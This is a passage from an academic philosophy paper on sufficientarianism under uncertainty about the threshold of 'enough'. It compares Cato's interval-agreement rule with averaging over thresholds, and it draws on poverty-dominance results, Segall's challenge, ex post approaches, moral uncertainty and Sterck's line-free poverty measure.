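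As Knight describes it, Casal's proposal has one threshold and applies a different principle above it. On her "sufficiency-constrained luck egalitarianism", people's choices can justify inequalities but can never justify anyone's having less than enough. Knight objects that she must therefore leave the saints at 100 and the sinners at 200, since that is the only way to ensure that everyone has enough. Uncertainty about the threshold makes this problem worse if the constraint is absolute. People's choices can then justify an inequality only above the highest threshold to which we give any credence, or when the expected shortfalls are equal. If we give some credence to arbitrarily high thresholds, responsibility matters only when expected shortfalls are equal.

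## Rankings on which all plausible thresholds agree

Someone may be confident that the threshold lies between 10 and 50 but have no idea how likely each level in between is. Cato proposes a way of ranking distributions that needs only the two ends of such an interval. One distribution is better than another if and only if fewer people fall short at every threshold in the interval. If fewer people fall short in one distribution at some thresholds and in the other distribution at others, Cato calls the two incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

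He uses this rule to answer a complaint about extreme sacrifices. Suppose one person is at 9 and another at 10,000, and a policy would put both at 11. If the threshold is certain to be 10, a headcounter must support the policy, although the richer person loses 9,989 units and the poorer one gains 2. If the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 50, the policy leaves nobody short at thresholds up to 11, but at higher thresholds two people fall short instead of one, so the policy is not an improvement under this rule.

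### The case for an interval

Cato has other reasons for using an interval besides vagueness and disagreement about the threshold. If we accept 10 as the threshold, it is hard to insist that someone at 9.99 has too little, and a single level is unlikely to suit people in very different circumstances. He also draws on population ethics, where the critical level is the level of well-being at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Some philosophers have replaced that level with a range, and Cato thinks a sufficiency interval works in much the same way.

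The interval gives Cato a partial reply to Casal and Arneson's arbitrariness objection. On his view, redistribution matters below the interval and doesn't matter above it, and within it, whether redistribution matters is indeterminate. He admits that the two ends still need a defence. He mentions the option of using the lowest and highest thresholds we can imagine, but hopes for a narrower interval.

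A wider interval leaves more distributions incommensurable. Cato proves that any verdict we reach with a wide interval also holds for any narrower interval inside it, so if we narrow the interval as we learn more, we never have to take back a verdict. The converse is false, since putting both people at 40 is an improvement if the interval runs from 15 to 40, but not if it runs from 10 to 50. If we average over thresholds instead, learning more can reverse a verdict. The headcounter with credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in thresholds of 8, 10 and 12 gives the two units to Ben, but she would give them to Ana if she learned that the threshold was 8.

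Cato also proves that the rule is transitive. If X has fewer people below each threshold than Y, and Y has fewer than Z, then X has fewer than Z.

### Verdicts that no credences could overturn

Cato's rule does not use credences, but its verdicts are exactly those that everyone who confines her credence to the interval would share. If fewer people fall short in X than in Y at every threshold in the interval, X has the lower expected headcount however we divide our credence over the interval. And if X does not have fewer people below some threshold, someone who is certain of that threshold will not rank X above Y. The same is true if we weight each threshold by how bad it would be to fall below it. A sufficientarian who adds up shortfalls and follows an agreement rule therefore doesn't have to choose between absolute and normalised gaps, since both give the same ranking at any single threshold.

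Cato requires that strictly fewer people fall short at every plausible threshold, so a tie at any one of them blocks the verdict. Raising two people from 11 to 49 does not count as an improvement, because at a threshold of 10 neither fell short before the change. One of Cato's own examples also contains a tie. He compares levels of 9, 9, 15, 40 and 10,000 with levels of 9, 15, 25, 100 and 150, and says that the second distribution has fewer people below every threshold from 10 to 50. But at a threshold of 30, three people fall short in each.

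We could repair the rule by calling X better if it has fewer people below at least one threshold and no more people below any other. The repaired rule is still transitive, and no credences over the interval could reverse its verdicts, though some could turn them into ties. But the repair undoes much of Cato's reply to the complaint about sacrifice. Suppose the poorer person rises from 9 to 11 while the richer one falls from 10,000 to 50. Nobody now falls short at thresholds up to 11, and one person still falls short at every higher threshold. The repaired rule counts this as an improvement, although one person loses 9,950 units so that another can gain 2.

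Cato's strict version blocks this because the headcount has to fall by at least one at every threshold from 10 to 50. That requires people's well-being within the interval to rise by at least 40 units in total. Cato describes this as the minimum that one badly off person must gain, but the gain can be spread over several people. If four people at 9, 20, 30 and 40 move to 20, 30, 40 and 50, the headcount falls by one at every threshold, and nobody gains more than 11 units.

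So the strict rule limits sacrifices for small gains only by failing to count as improvements many changes that benefit everyone. This seems too serious a drawback, especially since averaging can reject the policy in Cato's original example without it.

### Two people at 9 and 10,000

Now suppose the policy would put both people at some level w between 10 and 50. Before the policy, only the poorer person falls short, whatever the threshold T is. After it, nobody falls short if T is w or lower, and both do if T is higher. The table shows how large w must be for the policy to be better, first if it must be better on every threshold and then if we spread our credence in T evenly from 10 to 50.

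| Step | Headcount | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total without the policy | 1 | T − 9 | (T − 9)² |
| Total with the policy, if T is above w | 2 | 2(T − w) | 2(T − w)² |
| Condition at T = 50, the most demanding threshold | w is at least 50 | 2(50 − w) < 41 | 2(50 − w)² < 41² |
| **Agreement requires** | **w of at least 50** | **w above 29.5** | **w above 21.0** |
| Average without the policy | 1 | 21 | 574.3 |
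| Average with the policy | (50 − w)/20 | (50 − w)²/40 | (50 − w)³/60 |
| **Even averaging requires** | **w above 30** | **w above 21.0** | **w above 17.5** |

Averaging the headcount over the thresholds requires almost the same w as getting all thresholds to agree on the gap, and averaging the gap requires almost the same w as getting them to agree on the squared gap. This is because spreading credence evenly over thresholds raises the exponent on the shortfall by one, and the top threshold determines whether all thresholds agree. The values of w would match exactly if the interval of thresholds started at 9, the poorer person's level.

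In Cato's original version, where w is 11, the expected headcount rises from 1 to 1.95 and the expected gap from 21 to about 38. Averaging therefore counts the policy as worse than doing nothing, while Cato's rule implies only that it is not better. He acknowledges this in a footnote, calling the reason behind his argument "not affirmative, but passive". Critics of sufficientarianism usually think that such a policy would be a serious mistake, so averaging is a fuller answer to them. But averaging doesn't always protect the rich. If w is 31, averaging the headcount supports the policy, and the richer person must give up 9,969 units.

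### Agreement that takes depth into account

Cato knows that his headcount rule ignores how badly off people are below the interval. He compares a distribution in which one person is at −8 and another at 8 with one in which both are at 0. Two people fall short at every threshold from 10 to 50 in both distributions, so the rule ranks them as equally good. To avoid this, he suggests using Crisp's formula, which adds up min{g(w), g(T)}, and calling one distribution better only if it has the higher sum at every threshold in the interval. The distribution with both people at 0 is then better, because each further gain in well-being raises g by less. More generally, a Pigou–Dalton transfer is an improvement by this standard whenever the recipient starts below the interval.

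Taking into account how far people fall below the threshold also produces more agreement. Suppose Ana has 7 units and Ben has 9, we can give two more to either of them, and the possible thresholds are 8, 10 and 12. Counting the people below the threshold favours Ana at 8 and Ben at 10. Adding up the gaps favours Ana at 8 and 10 and produces a tie at 12, so the repaired rule gives her the units but the strict rule does not. Squaring the gaps before adding them favours Ana at all three thresholds, with totals of 0, 2 and 18 if she gets the units and 1, 9 and 26 if Ben does.

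### Poverty dominance

Economists used agreement between poverty lines to compare poverty long before Cato. In *On the Measurement of Poverty*, Atkinson (1987) responded to sceptics who said that a different poverty line might reverse the official finding that poverty had increased. He recommended comparing headcounts at every line in a plausible range. In the United States, a larger share of people were poor in 1982 than in 1974 or 1979 at every line he examined, up to 150% of the official one.

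The comparison between 1974 and 1979 was less clear. The headcount was the same in both years at the official line, lower in 1974 at the lower lines he examined, and higher in 1974 at higher ones. But the poverty gap was larger in 1979 at the official line and for some distance above and below it, so the two years could be ranked by poverty gap over that range even though the headcount gave no consistent ranking.

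If one distribution's headcount is no higher than another's at every line from the bottom of the scale up to some maximum, we don't need to choose a measure either. The gap and the squared gap come from areas under the headcount curve, so that distribution also does at least as well on both. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* concludes that when the headcount curves never cross, neither the choice of line nor the choice of measure affects the ranking.

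The comparison of headcounts must start from the bottom of the scale, even if nobody thinks the threshold could be that low. The gap at a threshold of 10 depends on how people are spread out below 10, which headcounts at thresholds of 10 and above don't show. Cato compares a distribution with two people at −8 and 8 to one with both at 0. Both people fall below every threshold from 10 to 50 in either distribution, but the total squared gap is 128 higher in the unequal one at each of these thresholds. The headcount curves differ only at lower thresholds, where they cross. One person falls short in the unequal distribution at thresholds of both 0 and 5, while the number in the equal distribution rises from none to two.

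Adding a third person, who is at 50 in the unequal distribution and at 9 in the equal one, removes the ties. At every threshold from 10 to 50, the unequal distribution now has two people below the threshold and the equal one has three. But at a threshold of 10, the total squared gap is 328 in the unequal distribution and 201 in the equal one. So even when headcounts favor the same distribution at every plausible threshold, someone who squares gaps need not accept that ranking.

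Atkinson shows how much agreement we need. Consider all poverty measures that add up a penalty for each person, where the penalty changes continuously with income and never rises with it. These measures agree that poverty is no higher in one distribution than in another, at every line up to some maximum, if and only if the headcount is no higher at any line from zero to that maximum. This holds even if everyone already agrees on the poverty line, because one of these measures could give weight only to incomes in some narrow range below it. If we also require that a transfer from a poorer to a richer person never lower measured poverty, it is enough for the gap to be no higher at any of these lines. (Atkinson assumes that nobody is below zero. In Cato's pair, we would have to start at −8.)

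In *Poverty orderings and welfare dominance* (1988), Foster and Shorrocks find that if the threshold can take any positive value, agreement at every threshold corresponds to first-degree welfare dominance for the headcount, second-degree for the gap, and third-degree for a measure sensitive to distribution among the poor. First-degree dominance means that every ranking that adds up the same rising function of each person's well-being gives the same verdict. Second-degree dominance means that all such rankings agree if their function rises by less and less as well-being increases. All prioritarians therefore accept the verdict when adding up gaps gives the same one at every possible threshold.

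*Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) makes a related suggestion about credences. If we choose a threshold at random and count how many people we expect to reach it, varying the probabilities should produce every linear ranking that satisfies a weak form of monotonicity, roughly that a gain never makes things worse. Headcounters who are open to any threshold would therefore agree on very little. In the case of the people at 9 and 10,000, they would all support the policy only if w were at least 10,000. Gap-adders would all support it only if w were above 5,004.5, the original average, in which case the total would rise too. So when we require agreement, the upper limit on the threshold makes the ranking distinctively sufficientarian.

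### Silence when a choice must be made

Averaging never contradicts a verdict that holds at every threshold, so the two approaches differ only where there is no such verdict. Atkinson defends agreement by saying that "partial answers are better than no answers". This is persuasive when we want to know whether poverty has risen, since we can report that it depends on the line. A partial answer is less helpful when Ana and Ben are waiting for two units that only one of them can have. If we count heads and accept Cato's rule, we can't even say that helping either of them is better than wasting the units, because both options tie with waste at a threshold of 12.

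*Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* (2024) presents this kind of lack of ranking as an advantage. If our principles do not rank two ways of distributing health resources, a decision procedure, such as a hospital committee or a lottery, can play a significant part. But when thresholds disagree, Cato's rule does not rank the options, whether the thresholds are evenly divided or nearly all on one side. If the policy would put both people at 45, someone with evenly spread credence is 7/8 confident that both would have enough, and it would be odd for her to toss a coin because of the other 1/8.

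The outermost thresholds also have too much influence. Suppose we keep 99% of our credence evenly spread from 10 to 50 and spread the remaining 1% evenly from 50 to 100. For all headcounters to agree, w must now be at least 100 instead of 50, and for all gap-adders to agree, it must be more than 54.5 instead of 29.5. If we average instead, the required levels rise only slightly, from 30 to about 30.2 for the headcount and from 21.0 to about 21.3 for the gap. Absolute priority caused a similar problem, because a tiny credence in a high threshold could decide a choice. Here such a credence can only prevent a verdict, which is less harmful, but we still need a way to decide which thresholds are too unlikely to include.

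If we instead require only that thresholds with most of our credence agree, the resulting ranking can fail to be transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue that "almost better" is not transitive either, in a discussion of Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, and they compare this to Condorcet's paradox of voting. With thresholds, it can happen when 8, 10 and 12 are equally likely and we rank one distribution above another if it has the lower headcount at two of the three.

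| Levels of the four people | Below 8 | Below 10 | Below 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 9, 9, 9, 13 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Y: 7, 11, 11, 11 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Z: 7, 7, 13, 13 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

X beats Y at 8 and 12, Y beats Z at 8 and 10, and Z beats X at 10 and 12. A two-thirds requirement would therefore rank X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Raising the requirement to 95% makes the shortest possible cycle longer but doesn't rule cycles out. Averaging avoids cycles by giving each distribution a single number, here an expected headcount of 2 for all three.

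Full agreement is transitive, and Cato says that this prevents money pumps, in which someone accepts a series of exchanges that leave her worse off. It does if she only moves to better options, but if she may also move between incommensurable ones, the repaired rule allows a similar result. From levels of 9 and 10,000 she could move to 30 and 30, and from there to 9 and 45. Neither step makes things worse according to the rule, but the final distribution is worse than the original, since the poorer person is back at 9 and the richer one has lost 9,955 units. She can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, but then what she may do depends on her past choices.

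The best argument for requiring thresholds to agree is that averaging over them uses credences nobody can defend very precisely, but often we don't need much precision. In the case of the people at 9 and 10,000, putting both at w lowers the expected headcount whenever more than half of our credence is on thresholds of w or lower. Someone who is sure only that her median threshold is below 35 can therefore support putting both people at 35, although Cato's rule would give no verdict.

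She could look for agreement among credence distributions instead of thresholds, and accept a verdict if it follows from every distribution she finds reasonable. Zheng does something similar for fuzzy poverty measures by working out when they agree on which of two distributions has more poverty. If she considers every credence distribution over the interval reasonable, including certainty about any one threshold, she is back to Cato's rule. The fewer she considers reasonable, the closer she comes to ordinary averaging.

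She can also average over thresholds but require agreement between measures, which were the hardest to average over because they lack a common unit. If her credence is spread evenly over thresholds from 10 to 50, the policy lowers both the expected headcount and the expected gap when w is above 30, so she should support it. It raises both when w is below about 21, so she should oppose it. She needs an exchange rate between the measures only when w is between these levels. If w is 25, for example, the policy raises the expected headcount by 0.25 and lowers the expected gap by about 5.4. With equal credence in the two measures, she should then support the policy if one person below the threshold counts for less than 21.5 units of shortfall.

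## Whether the averaged view is still sufficientarian

Averaging over thresholds gives a sufficientarian a verdict when the thresholds disagree, but one could argue that the view she then acts on is no longer sufficientarian. If she adds up gaps and we know how well off everyone is, she ranks distributions by a curve that rises by less and less as people become better off, and almost any prioritarian curve corresponds to some set of credences. Prioritarianism is usually defined only by how it ranks distributions, and on that definition someone whose credence covers the whole scale is a prioritarian.

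The other answer is that she is a sufficientarian who is unsure how much is enough. With the usual credences in thresholds of 8, 10 and 12, she gives a small benefit to Ben three quarters of the weight of one to Ana because there is a 1/4 chance that Ben already has enough. A prioritarian gives Ben's benefit less weight simply because he is better off than Ana. Timmer defines sufficientarianism by a person's reasons for giving priority, and she qualifies under his definition.

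It matters which answer we give, because in some cases this difference in reasons would lead the two people to act differently.

### Learning where the threshold is

Suppose a headcounter could find out the threshold before giving two units to Ana or Ben. If she doesn't find out, she gives them to Ben and lowers the expected headcount by 0.5. If she does, she gives them to Ana when the threshold is 8 and to Ben when it is 10, and in either case one more person has enough. When it is 12, neither can reach it. So before she finds out, she can expect to lower the headcount by 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75.

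Someone who adds up gaps doesn't need the information in this case, because giving the units to Ana is at least as good as giving them to Ben at all three thresholds. The information would be useful if the choice were between giving Ben three units and giving Ana two.

| Threshold | Credence | Gap falls by, if Ana gets two units | If Ben gets three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
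| 12 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.75 | 1.25 |

If she doesn't know the threshold, she helps Ana and lowers the expected gap by 1.75. If she learns it first, she helps Ana when it is 8 or 10 and Ben when it is 12, so she can expect to lower the gap by 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 2. To learn the threshold, she would accept a reduction of up to a third of a unit in whichever benefit she then gave. She only needs to know whether it is 12, while the headcounter in the original choice only needs to know whether it is 8.

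A prioritarian with the same curve also helps Ana and values doing so at 1.75. She gains nothing by learning how much is enough, because her weights, unlike the gap-adder's, don't depend on it. If the gap-adder rules out a threshold of 8, her credences in 10 and 12 rise to 2/3 and 1/3, and a small benefit to Ben now counts as much as one to Ana, since both certainly fall short.

A prioritarian can also be uncertain about how steeply the weight she gives to benefits should fall as people become better off, and she too would want to find out. Once she did, her weights would still follow a curve, whereas the gap-adder would end up with a weight of 1 below some level and 0 above it. The two disagree about what a fully informed person would do, which seems a good reason to give them different names.

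This reason disappears if "enough" is vague, as Cato thinks, because no inquiry could then narrow the range of thresholds to a single level. Someone who averaged over that range would keep her gradually falling weights however much she learned. Only her explanation of the weights would then seem to make her a sufficientarian.

### The top of the scale

The gap-adder gives no weight to benefits above 12, the highest threshold she considers possible, whereas a prioritarian gives some weight to benefits at every level. She is indifferent between giving one unit to a person at 13, giving a hundred units to a person at 20, and giving nothing to either. So for everyone above 12, she still accepts the negative thesis that inequalities don't matter once people have enough.

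If she has some credence in arbitrarily high thresholds, how much of the negative thesis survives in practice depends on how quickly that credence falls as the thresholds get higher. If her credence that the threshold is above w is e^(−w/10), a small benefit to a person at 100 counts for about 1/22,000 of what it would count for at zero, which is negligible for most purposes. If her credence is 10/(10 + w), the same benefit counts for 1/11, and she will care a good deal about inequalities among people who are very well off. It is much more natural to call the first person a sufficientarian than the second, although both give some weight to everyone.

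### Segall's challenge

The sufficientarian reading of the averaged view assumes that it matters whether people have enough. Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, argues that no value supports this assumption. He objects to sufficientarianism as a view about which outcomes are better and leaves aside versions about what we owe each other. His objection would apply even if we knew exactly where the threshold was.

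He begins by asking for whom it is better when a benefit goes to someone below the threshold. It need not be better for the recipient, since sufficientarians would prefer to give a spoonful of caviar to a hungry homeless person rather than a wealthy gourmet even if both would gain exactly the same amount of well-being from it. Nor need it be better for the group, since with the threshold at 20, sufficientarians prefer well-being levels of 21 and 22 to levels of 19 and 25, although the total is lower.

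Segall concludes that the value must be impersonal, meaning it can make an outcome better without making it better for anyone. Egalitarians can appeal to equality, and prioritarians to the greater urgency of helping people who are worse off. He considers virtue, desert, autonomy, priority and fairness as possible values for sufficientarians, and finds that none explains why a threshold should matter.

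If he is right, a credence of 1/2 that the threshold is 10 concerns the location of something morally unimportant. Learning the location would be worthless, and the weights could only be read as prioritarian.

However, Segall seems to ask more of sufficientarians than of their rivals. He deliberately doesn't examine the values behind equality and priority, and he accepts as fundamental the claim that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, which is little more than prioritarianism restated. A sufficientarian could similarly say that it is bad in itself for people to lack enough, and worse the more they lack. Segall could reply that this leaves the threshold unexplained. That is true, but prioritarians haven't explained how quickly the value of a benefit falls as its recipient becomes better off either.

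Another of his remarks applies more directly to the averaged view. He says that a view isn't distinctively sufficientarian if it gives benefits below the threshold more weight than equally large benefits above it, but not absolute priority, because egalitarians and prioritarians accept this too. But they disagree with the averaged view about benefits to people above every threshold. Given a choice between one unit for a person at 13 and one for a person at 20, egalitarians and prioritarians would help the person at 13, while the gap-adder with thresholds of 8, 10 and 12 would be indifferent.

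### Risk to well-being

We rarely know exactly how well off a policy will make people, and we can apply sufficientarianism under this uncertainty in two ways. The ex ante form works out each person's expected level of well-being and then measures how far it falls short of the threshold. The ex post form measures the person's shortfall in each possible outcome and then averages these shortfalls, weighted by probability. Suppose that the threshold is 10 and a person is equally likely to end up at 8 or 14. Her expected level is 11, so she has no shortfall on the ex ante form. On the ex post form, her expected shortfall is 1/2 × 2 = 1.

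Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, develop the ex post form. They point out that the ex ante form can ignore a very deep shortfall if it is improbable enough. One of their rankings maximises the expected number of people with enough. Another minimises the expected sum of shortfalls, possibly giving deeper ones more weight, and gives no value to benefits above the threshold.

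Their main condition is that people whose prospects are the same whichever option we choose should not affect the choice. For instance, discovering that Cleopatra's life was miserable should not influence public policy today. The ranking that minimises shortfalls meets this condition. It is also continuous, unlike the ranking that counts how many people fall below the threshold.

With a known threshold, the ex post form produces the same kind of gradual weights as averaging over thresholds. Suppose the threshold is certain to be 10, and a person will end up at her expected level with probability 1/2, two units below it with probability 1/4, and two units above it with probability 1/4. A small increase in her expected level raises all three possible levels, but it reduces her shortfall only in the outcomes where she is below 10. Her priority weight is therefore the probability that she falls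 short.

| Priority weight at an expected level of | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post gap, threshold certain to be 10 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Ex ante gap, threshold certain to be 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ex post weights are the same as those of a gap-adder who knows everyone's well-being but has credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in thresholds of 8, 10 and 12. If a person's level is m + e, where m is her expected level and e is her luck, she falls short of T when m is below T − e, so uncertainty about e has the same effect as uncertainty about the threshold. The ex ante form depends only on m, so its weight drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold however risky people's prospects are. On that form, only uncertainty about the threshold itself can make the weights fall gradually.

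A sufficientarian who can't predict how well off people will be is still a sufficientarian. Yet if she knows the threshold and uses the ex post form, she treats expected levels just as the averaged view treats known ones. This suggests that we shouldn't classify people by the shape of their weighting curves alone. The parallel is imperfect, though, because her weights return to a single step once she knows how well off everyone is, whereas the averaged view's weights still fall gradually.

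When both the threshold and people's levels are uncertain, we average over both. If the two are independent, a prioritarian who uses the same curve and also averages over outcomes will agree with the gap-adder about every risky choice. They can disagree if the threshold and a person's level depend on the same unknown fact.

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that taking part in politics is a component of well-being. The threshold is 12 if it is and 8 if it isn't. An activist's well-being is also 12 if it is and 8 if it isn't, so she has exactly enough either way and her expected gap is zero. A recluse's well-being is 8 if it is and 12 if it isn't, so he falls four units short in the first case and his expected gap is 2. The prioritarian has no reason to favour either of them, since each is equally likely to be at 8 or 12. The gap-adder would give a small benefit to the recluse, because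 he might not have enough, while the activist certainly does.

Segall uses risky choices to show that sufficientarians sometimes recommend options that are better for nobody. In one of his examples, the threshold is 20 and Bob can have either a treatment that will certainly leave him at 21 or one that will leave him at 19 or 30 with equal probability. A sufficientarian who gives absolute priority to benefits below the threshold must choose the safe treatment, and so must one who adds up shortfalls below the threshold. But the risky treatment gives Bob 3.5 more units on average, and Segall finds it plausible that this treatment is in Bob's best interests.

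Adler and colleagues prove that a ranking that gives ex post absolute priority to people below the threshold can't also favour every option that raises everyone's expected well-being, even when everyone faces the same risk. Uncertainty about the threshold can remove this conflict in Bob's case. If we spread our credence evenly from 10 to 30, his expected gap is about 2.0 with the safe treatment and 1.5 with the risky one, so we should choose the risky one. The same is true of any even spread centred on 20 that extends at least 5.9 units in each direction. The general conflict remains, but ex post prioritarians face it too.

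### Uncertainty between theories of justice

In the cases so far, uncertainty has made sufficientarianism look more like prioritarianism. *Moral Uncertainty and Distributive Sufficiency* (Bukoski 2021) argues that uncertainty can also lead people who aren't convinced of sufficientarianism to act on a sufficiency principle. Bukoski considers someone who divides her credence between libertarian, sufficientarian and egalitarian theories of justice. He argues that if her credences are reasonable and she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she should support redistribution up to a low or moderate threshold and no further.

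He compares what is at stake if each theory is wrong. Libertarians like Robert Nozick think it is unjust to tax some people to meet the basic needs of others. If they are mistaken, following their advice would be a grave wrong, because losing resources does the most harm to people who have little. Taxing some people to benefit others who already have a fair amount does less good if the libertarians are mistaken, and is still unjust if they are right.

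Adding a libertarian view to the running example shows how a threshold emerges from this. The numbers are invented, and they leave out egalitarianism, which would favour more redistribution. Suppose we could tax someone far above 12 to give one unit to a person lower down. On the libertarian view, this is a wrong as bad as one unit of shortfall. On the sufficientarian view, it removes one unit of shortfall if the recipient is below the threshold, and our credences about where the threshold lies are the same as before. The table gives the expected value of the transfer.

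| Recipient's level | Below 8 | 8 to 10 | 10 to 12 | Above 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in libertarianism 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Credence in libertarianism 1/6 | 2/3 | 11/24 | 1/24 | −1/6 |

If our credence in libertarianism is 1/3, we should tax to help people until they reach 10, and if it is 1/6, until they reach 12. The benefit of a transfer still declines gradually as the recipient becomes better off, as averaging over thresholds implies. Taxation has a definite cut-off because, according to libertarianism, taking each unit is equally wrong, and at some level the benefit becomes too small to outweigh that wrong. So Bukoski's result is consistent with the averaging result.

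Reaching the cut-off has no special value for anyone, so it isn't a threshold in the usual sufficientarian sense. Bukoski calls his proposal a second-order principle. He compares it to Shields's shift thesis because benefits above the cut-off remain desirable but no longer justify coercion. Someone could act on this principle without having the non-instrumental reasons that Timmer requires of a sufficientarian.

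Bukoski thinks his argument helps make the threshold less arbitrary. It does so for any one person, since the cut-off follows from her credences and what she thinks is at stake. But he acknowledges that people with different credences will arrive at different cut-offs, and he expects them to need some pragmatic compromise.

A more serious difficulty is that the cut-off depends on how bad the libertarian wrong is compared with a unit of shortfall. If it is twice as bad, a credence of 1/6 in libertarianism lowers the cut-off from 12 to 10. If it is more than five times as bad, then at that credence we should not tax anyone to help anyone. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) defends the rule only for cases where it can be applied, and it is far from clear that this is one of them.

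In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney argues that how we should combine moral theories depends on their content, including the claims that explain their verdicts. A libertarian who treats property rights as constraints on what we may do, rather than as one value among others, may reject any number for how bad a unit of tax is. Treating it as infinitely bad would only bring back the problem of fanaticism.

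Expected choiceworthiness also fits poorly with theories that leave people free to choose. As *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options* points out, the rule permits more than one option only when options tie for the highest score. Libertarians think the owner of a fortune may keep it or give it away, but the rule would nearly always permit only one of these. This is a bigger problem for advice about private giving than for Bukoski's argument about taxation, because libertarians don't regard taxation as optional.

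Bukoski also mentions the objection that we can be uncertain about how to respond to moral uncertainty, and then about how to respond to that uncertainty, and so on. This objection applies equally to averaging over thresholds. But averaging avoids the problem of comparing stakes as long as we use a single measure of shortfall, so Bukoski's conclusion is less secure than the averaging result.

### Measuring poverty without a line

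Someone who thinks the averaged view is prioritarian anyway might prefer to drop the threshold. In *How Many Days to Get a Dollar?*, the economist Olivier Sterck (2025) proposes a poverty measure without one. He defines a person's poverty as the number of days she needs to get one dollar, which is 1 divided by her daily income. A person on $0.50 a day needs two days, and a person on $10 a day needs a tenth of a day. A country's poverty is the average over all its residents, however rich.

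His main reason is that the choice of line can determine whether poverty seems to have fallen. At a line of $2.15 a day, the share of the world's population in poverty fell from 38% in 1990 to 8.5% in 2024. At much higher lines, such as $30, the share fell only slightly and the number of poor people rose. On his measure, poverty fell by about 55%, from just under half a day per dollar to roughly five hours. The World Bank has adopted a version of the measure to monitor what it calls shared prosperity. Its version is scaled to $25 a day, which doesn't affect any ranking.

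The measure also satisfies the transfer axiom and transfer sensitivity, and we can break it down by region. Applied to well-being, it ranks distributions by the sum of −1/w, one of the prioritarian functions we could use in Nagel's case of the two children. Giving the two units to Ana raises this sum by about 0.032, and giving them to Ben raises it by about 0.020, so Ana gets them.

We can't plausibly explain this measure as adding up people's gaps from an uncertain line. Sterck treats anyone with a recorded income below $0.25 a day as having $0.25. From that level upwards, the measure corresponds to a credence of (0.25/y)² that the line is above $y a day. This credence is 1% at $2.50 and 1 in 10,000 at $25, and hardly anyone is 99% confident that $2.50 a day is enough. So someone who switches to this measure does more than restate her uncertainty in a simpler way, because she gives much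 more priority to the very poorest than she would by adding up gaps with reasonable credences.

Sterck supports the measure with a survey of 2,268 people in Kenya, India, South Africa and the United States and about 250 academics and policymakers. He told most of them that nobody can meet their basic needs on less than $2.50 a day, and asked them to compare a person on $1 with a person on $3. The most common answer, from 58% of the public and 45% of the experts, was that the first person is about three times poorer. Only 19% of the public and 27% of the experts said that the first is poor and the second is not. But dividing the incomes also gives "three times poorer", so some respondents may have been doing arithmetic rather than expressing a view about poverty. Their choices about whom to help are better evidence. More than 70% gave extra money to the poorer of two people, even when the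 money could have lifted the other one over the line.

Dropping the threshold still leaves us uncertain about how quickly priority should fall as income rises. On Sterck's measure, a small gain counts for a quarter as much when the recipient's income is twice as high, which corresponds to a value of 2 for what economists call inequality aversion. The average values in his survey are 2.11 for the experts and 2.41 for the public, but only about 1.13 when the question mentions taxation. A prioritarian could divide her credence over these values, and would then average over curves instead of thresholds.

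The measure is also very sensitive to errors in the lowest recorded incomes, so Sterck sets a minimum income. Without that minimum, one person recorded at one cent a day would add as much to measured poverty as a hundred people at $1 a day.

For a sufficientarian, the greatest loss is that the measure sets no level at which people have enough. If everyone in a country had $1,000 a day, average poverty would be about a minute and a half per dollar, and it would still fall if the richest person's income doubled.
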